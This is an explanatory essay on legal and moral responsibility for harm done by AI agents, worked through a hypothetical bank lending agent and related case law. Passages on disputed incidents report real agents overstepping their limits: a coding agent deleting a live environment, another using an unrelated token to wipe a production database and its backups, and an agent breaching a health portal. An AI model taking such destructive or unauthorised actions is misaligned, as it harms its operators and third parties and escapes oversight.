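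A bank using a hosted model could not meet R5, R6 or R7 without the provider's help. According to Mahale, the bank can determine which component caused an outcome only from L2 upwards, but the four sets of lending runs show that this is too strict. Those runs needed the stored texts, a safe copy of the database, a fixed rule for the outcome and continued access to the same model, but not the original random draws. The bank could use them to learn how the page and the instruction usually affect the outcome, but it would need the rest of L2 to determine what either did in the run the customer disputes.

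Nobody has tested the specification on a live system. Mahale derived the requirements from the mathematics and estimated their costs by reasoning, and no provider has tried to meet them. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the signals that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, can be used to find the steps with the largest effects. Mahale could not run it because no live agent making regulated decisions was available.

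## Assigning responsibility to people and organisations

In the lending case, replays traced the unapproved increase to the old policy page and the missing instruction. This doesn't tell the bank whether to discipline anyone, or who bears the loss if the customer stops paying. The same record has to help answer three questions:

- What caused the outcome?
- Who had a duty to prevent it, and the power to do so?
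- Who must pay for it or put it right?

The clerk's request was a cause of the change, since the limit would otherwise have stayed at 5,000 euros, but making the request was part of the clerk's job. A manager who skipped a compulsory review of the agent's tone would have breached a duty without affecting the limit. The bank may have to honour the new limit even if all its employees followed the rules.

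The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) between causing something, having a role with duties attached, being liable to pay or be punished, and having the capacity to understand and control one's conduct. In the audit verdict of Nian and colleagues, the entry for responsibility can be a system component or a chain of components. A component can be a cause, but duties and liability must fall on a person or an organisation.

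### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and influence its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, and so can an operator who follows the manual. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

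The bank's agent was unpredictable even without learning, because the text it read could change its behaviour as much as learning could. Nobody at the bank could have predicted a limit of 15,000 for this customer.

Critics reply that responsibility rarely requires foreseeing the exact harm. A dog's owner can know that dogs bite without knowing whom theirs will bite. Likewise, anyone who runs a search index can foresee that replaced pages will turn up in it. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson added that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices about who must answer for a technology. An organisation can close much of that gap by assigning duties before it deploys an agent.

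The disagreement is therefore about whether people must have foreseen a particular act, or only a kind of risk, to be held responsible. If foreseeing the kind of risk is enough, the bank needs evidence of what its staff knew. After three reports of outdated pages in search results, for example, the owner of the pages would find it much harder to say that the fourth was unexpected.

In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher pointed out that people who suffer harm often want to see somebody punished, but there may be nobody who deserves it. Better records won't necessarily close this gap, since a complete record may show that everyone took reasonable care. Somebody can still owe compensation in such a case, because compensation doesn't always depend on blame.

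### The nearest person and the many hands

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion centred on their errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

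If the agent works under a clerk's account, the clerk risks being blamed unfairly for its actions, because the clerk's name is the only one in the database. A supervisor whose job is to click "approve" may face the same risk. But sometimes the nearest person is at fault, and excusing every operator would give operators less reason to pay attention. A record of what the supervisor's screen displayed, and whether refusing was practical, helps to distinguish unfair blame from actual fault.

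When many people contribute to a decision, it can also happen that each blames the others and nobody is held responsible. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. In the lending case, one employee deleted a sentence, another left a page in an index, and a third decided that the database didn't need its own check.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by their own contribution and by what they knew or should have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because this ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming the whole organisation, because this lets individuals avoid answering for what they did. Under his approach, two people can each be fully at fault for the same outcome, since responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide. This suits the lending case better than assigning percentages of blame, because either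 employee could have prevented the increase without the other's help.

### Strict responsibility or responsibility by control

A simpler approach is to make the deployer pay for any harm the agent causes, whether or not anyone was careless. The victim doesn't have to look inside the system, and the deployer has a reason to investigate because it pays either way.

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) supplies the main economic argument for strict liability. Suppose an agent saves a bank 1.50 euros per application but, even with reasonable care, causes customers an average loss of 2 euros. If the bank has to pay only for harm caused by carelessness, it will keep using the agent, because the customers bear the loss. If it has to pay for all harm, it will stop using the agent or find a way to make it safer. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help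 Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, favours strict liability for AI operations because it would move risk from society to the companies that seek the revenue.

The main objection to holding the deployer responsible is that it may be unable to prevent the harm. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks. The committee wants to place the duty on whoever can best prevent the harm.

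The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues in a model bill that the developers of the most powerful models have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. A companion proposal would make those developers strictly liable and void contracts that force others to cover the developers' losses.

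That argument is strong for a fault in the model's training but weak for the lending case, because the model's developer couldn't see the bank's policy index and didn't know about version 2.3. A rule that always assigns responsibility to the deployer, or always to the developer, will sometimes miss the party that had control.

A third position is that each party should answer for the influences it controls. NTIA, a US government agency, has asked for views on a version in which responsibility would depend on each party's ability to identify and reduce risks. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of the control this requires. On their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility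 for it.

Assigning responsibility by control avoids both objections, but it needs the most evidence. A victim would have to find out who controlled what before knowing whom to sue. Many legal systems reduce this burden through joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one responsible party. That party can then claim shares from the others. The detailed records then matter mainly when the companies dispute their shares.

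### Treating the agent as responsible

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with legal responsibility for compensating anyone they harmed. The best argument for the idea is that companies are also legal persons, though they have no minds of their own. If an agent had its own fund or insurance, a victim could claim from it without having to work out which human was at fault.

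The comparison with companies is imperfect because a company's liability puts pressure on its directors, who can lose their posts, and its owners, who can lose their investment. Making an agent pay puts pressure on people only if its owner has to refill the fund, and then the owner is paying. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Compulsory insurance could provide the same fund without creating a new kind of legal person. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary because existing persons and bodies could answer for the harm.

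### Principals and electronic agents

Commercial law already lets a program bind the person who uses it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of its terms. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent in the common-law sense, despite the Act's wording.

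The 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which a United Nations commission drafted for countries to adopt, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. A customer who applies for more credit and gets a limit of 15,000 euros has little reason to suspect a mistake, so under these rules the limit would probably bind the bank.

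Courts sometimes also need to know what a party had in mind. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated trades at about 250 times the market price, which the platform had cancelled as a mistake. The programs were deterministic, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew, found no knowledge of a mistake, and ruled against the platform. That test fits an agent badly, because nobody who wrote the lending agent's instructions had a figure of 15,000 in mind. A court would need evidence of what the people who configured and supervised the agent knew.

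Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied after travelling, and Air Canada refused the application.

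Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In February 2024, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

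The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada ordered the airline to pay without learning why its chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation was enough to establish who had to pay. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed because it hadn't supplied the relevant part of the contract. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but few companies are likely to repeat Air Canada's argument.

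### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer, so a configuration history can help claimants decide whom to sue. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are liable jointly and severally.

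The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Suppose an agent sold to households deletes a family's photo archive:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
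3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the family need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.
5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive would not help in the lending case because it compensates individuals for injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. The bank can't claim either, because it isn't an individual. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such legislation after incidents involving agents, including some during testing.

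### Proposals in the United States and Australia

On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) introduced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes civil penalties for violations. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

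The word "unintended" would make the records important, because a claimant trying to show that nobody intended an action would want the agent's instructions, the user's request and the text the agent read. The lending case fits the draft poorly, because the bank chose to use the agent and is also the party most likely to lose money.

Other American bills divide responsibility differently. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. The CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. VentureBeat (2025) describes the RISE Act of 2025 as offering developers conditional protection from liability in return for disclosing how they trained and specified their models. RISE would reward disclosure before a lawsuit, whereas the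 EU penalises companies for withholding evidence during one.

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI published its final report on 24 November 2026. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) paraphrases recommendation 22 as saying that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. This rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't specify which of the clerk, the bank and the provider is responsible. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, none of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet.

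### How a missing record shifts the burden of proof

Whoever brings a claim normally has to prove it, so a missing record usually hurts the claimant. Courts have long made exceptions when the other side is to blame for the missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

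Modern American rules are more cautious. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be replaced. A court may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. A bank that deleted its logs on a routine schedule, before it had any reason to expect a dispute, would probably face neither the measures nor the presumption.

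These rules give companies a reason not to keep records, because a company that never made a record has nothing to withhold or destroy. The EU directive's disclosure duty has the same problem, since it covers only evidence that the defendant has. The Commission's 2019 expert group proposed that if a log is missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, the court should presume whatever the log would have helped to prove, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

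The directive adopts part of this idea. Courts presume that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, and the recitals apply this presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging. But the logging requirement doesn't apply to many high-risk AI systems until December 2027.

Consumer credit law already puts some of the burden of proof on the bank. In *CA Consumer Finance* (2014), a case under the previous consumer credit directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that national law may not make borrowers prove that a lender failed to assess their creditworthiness, so the lender has to prove that it assessed them. A bank without records of its agent's run could therefore lose such a case even if the agent had done everything correctly.

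### Two disputed incidents

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud cost-tracking service went down in one of the company's cloud regions in mainland China. In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing Amazon employees, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate an environment.

Amazon blamed user error. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Afterwards it introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

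The two accounts are compatible. The permissions allowed the deletion and, if the newspaper's report is right, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon's argument shows that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but not that the agent played no part, because an engineer with the same permissions might never have chosen to delete the environment.

It isn't possible to tell from the public statements how much the agent contributed, because its instructions and trace aren't public. It also isn't publicly known whether the engineer approved the deletion itself or only a general request to fix a problem. An approval record with the exact command would show which, and the history of the role's permissions would show who had made them too broad.

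The other dispute involved more companies. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it met a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and said that nothing had warned him it could also delete data.

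Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and the design of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's chief executive said a customer's rogue AI had used a fully permissioned token to call an older interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway restored the data and added the delay.

Both sides agreed that the token allowed the deletion but disagreed over who should have prevented it. Railway could have offered tokens with narrower permissions, Crane could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and Cursor could have blocked the call. A saved copy of the screen on which Crane created the token would help show what he could have known.

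Crane also published the agent's written statement that it had broken its rules. This statement is weak evidence because the model generated it afterwards, in response to a question. Railway's repair shows that Railway could have prevented the loss, but not that it had a duty to. American courts generally don't accept such repairs as proof of fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

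Disputes like these are less likely when the same company builds and runs the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's health system. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI apologised and added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online without permission. The breach didn't become public until September.

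### Findings in the lending case

To reach findings about each party, the bank needs its own rules as well as its logs. Suppose they contain the following:

- A risk manager must approve any change that removes a human check. The change log for version 2.3 names the author and gives "none" as the approver.
- The owner of the policy pages must remove replaced pages from the search index. The archived copy of index 118 contains version 6 of the lending policy but not version 7.
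- Clerks don't have to check the limits that the agent sets.

| Party | Part in the outcome | Duty and power to prevent it | Records behind the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Started the run | None. The clerk saw neither the page nor the figure before the change | Delegation D1, which limits the agent to the policy in force; the log of human involvement |
| Author of version 2.3 | Removed the instruction to ask a human | Yes. The author needed approval and didn't get it | The two manifests, the stored instructions and the change log |
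| Owner of the policy pages | Left the old page where the agent could find it | Yes. The owner had a month to remove it | The retrieval record, the archived index and the dates of each policy version |
| Bank | Let the agent set limits above the cap, and let an unapproved configuration go live | Yes. It controlled the permissions, the database and the release process | The permissions in the manifest; the entry "None" for rules checked before the change |
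| Model provider | Supplied the model that chose 15,000 | None established | The model version, which was the same in 2.2 and 2.3; the replays; the contract |

The author and the page owner each breached a duty, and neither can use the other's mistake as an excuse. The author has a partial defence, because the deleted instruction applied only above 10,000 euros, so it did not enforce the 8,000 cap. Besanson warns that a system can be perfectly auditable against the wrong specification, and whoever chose the 10,000 threshold should answer for that choice.

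The bank's own failure is more serious than either employee's, because its software let one unreviewed edit and one old page produce a result that appeared unlawful under its own rules. A check outside the model would have stopped both. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could give refunds below 25 dollars. An 18-dollar refund went through, but the software blocked a 40-dollar refund regardless of the model's output.

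The finding on the model provider is the least certain. With the current page and version 2.3, the model set 15,000 in two of 50 replays, so it sometimes failed to apply a cap it had read. That didn't happen in the disputed run, when the model had read the old page. The bank also can't see whether the provider had changed its routing or filters that day. "None established" means the bank has no evidence against the provider, which is weaker than showing the provider did nothing wrong.

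The bank bears the financial loss. Suppose the customer draws 11,000 euros and repays nothing. The cap would have limited the customer to 8,000, so its breach accounts for 3,000 of the loss. The bank could try to recover this from the two employees, but employment law often limits such claims. German courts, for example, make employees pay nothing for slight negligence and only a share for ordinary negligence. A claim against the provider would depend on the contract.

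The customer still owes what they borrowed. The cap was the bank's internal rule, and breaking it doesn't prove the loan was unaffordable. If the customer claims it was, the bank has to show that it assessed their creditworthiness properly, using the score of 710 and the other information on file.

### The same case without the retrieval record

If the bank had kept everything except the record of what the agent retrieved, the log would show a policy search but not which version of the page it returned. An investigator might then assume that the agent read the current page and ignored the cap.

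Replays with the current page seem to support this. They rarely produce an unapproved limit of 15,000 under version 2.3 and never do under version 2.2, so the original run looks like a rare model error that a human check would have caught. The author of version 2.3 now appears to be the only employee at fault, and the provider comes under suspicion. Nobody has a reason to question the owner of the policy pages, and the old page stays in the index.

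A careful investigator could still suspect an outdated page. If the bank's archive has version 6, replays with that page give the outcome in 92% of runs, against 4% with the current page. Suppose the investigator first thought there was a 10% chance that the search had returned the old page. The outcome raises this to

(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 72%

The 4% comes from only two runs, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 13.5%. The answer would be about 90% at the low end of that range and about 43% at the high end. This is enough to justify searching the index for old pages, but too uncertain to justify disciplining the person who maintains them.

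If the bank sues the provider for a model that ignores instructions, the bank has to prove what the model read, which it can't do without the missing record. If the customer challenges the loan, the bank again has the burden of proof, and it can't show which lending policy its agent applied. The clerk is still free of blame, because the delegation record and the log of human involvement survive.
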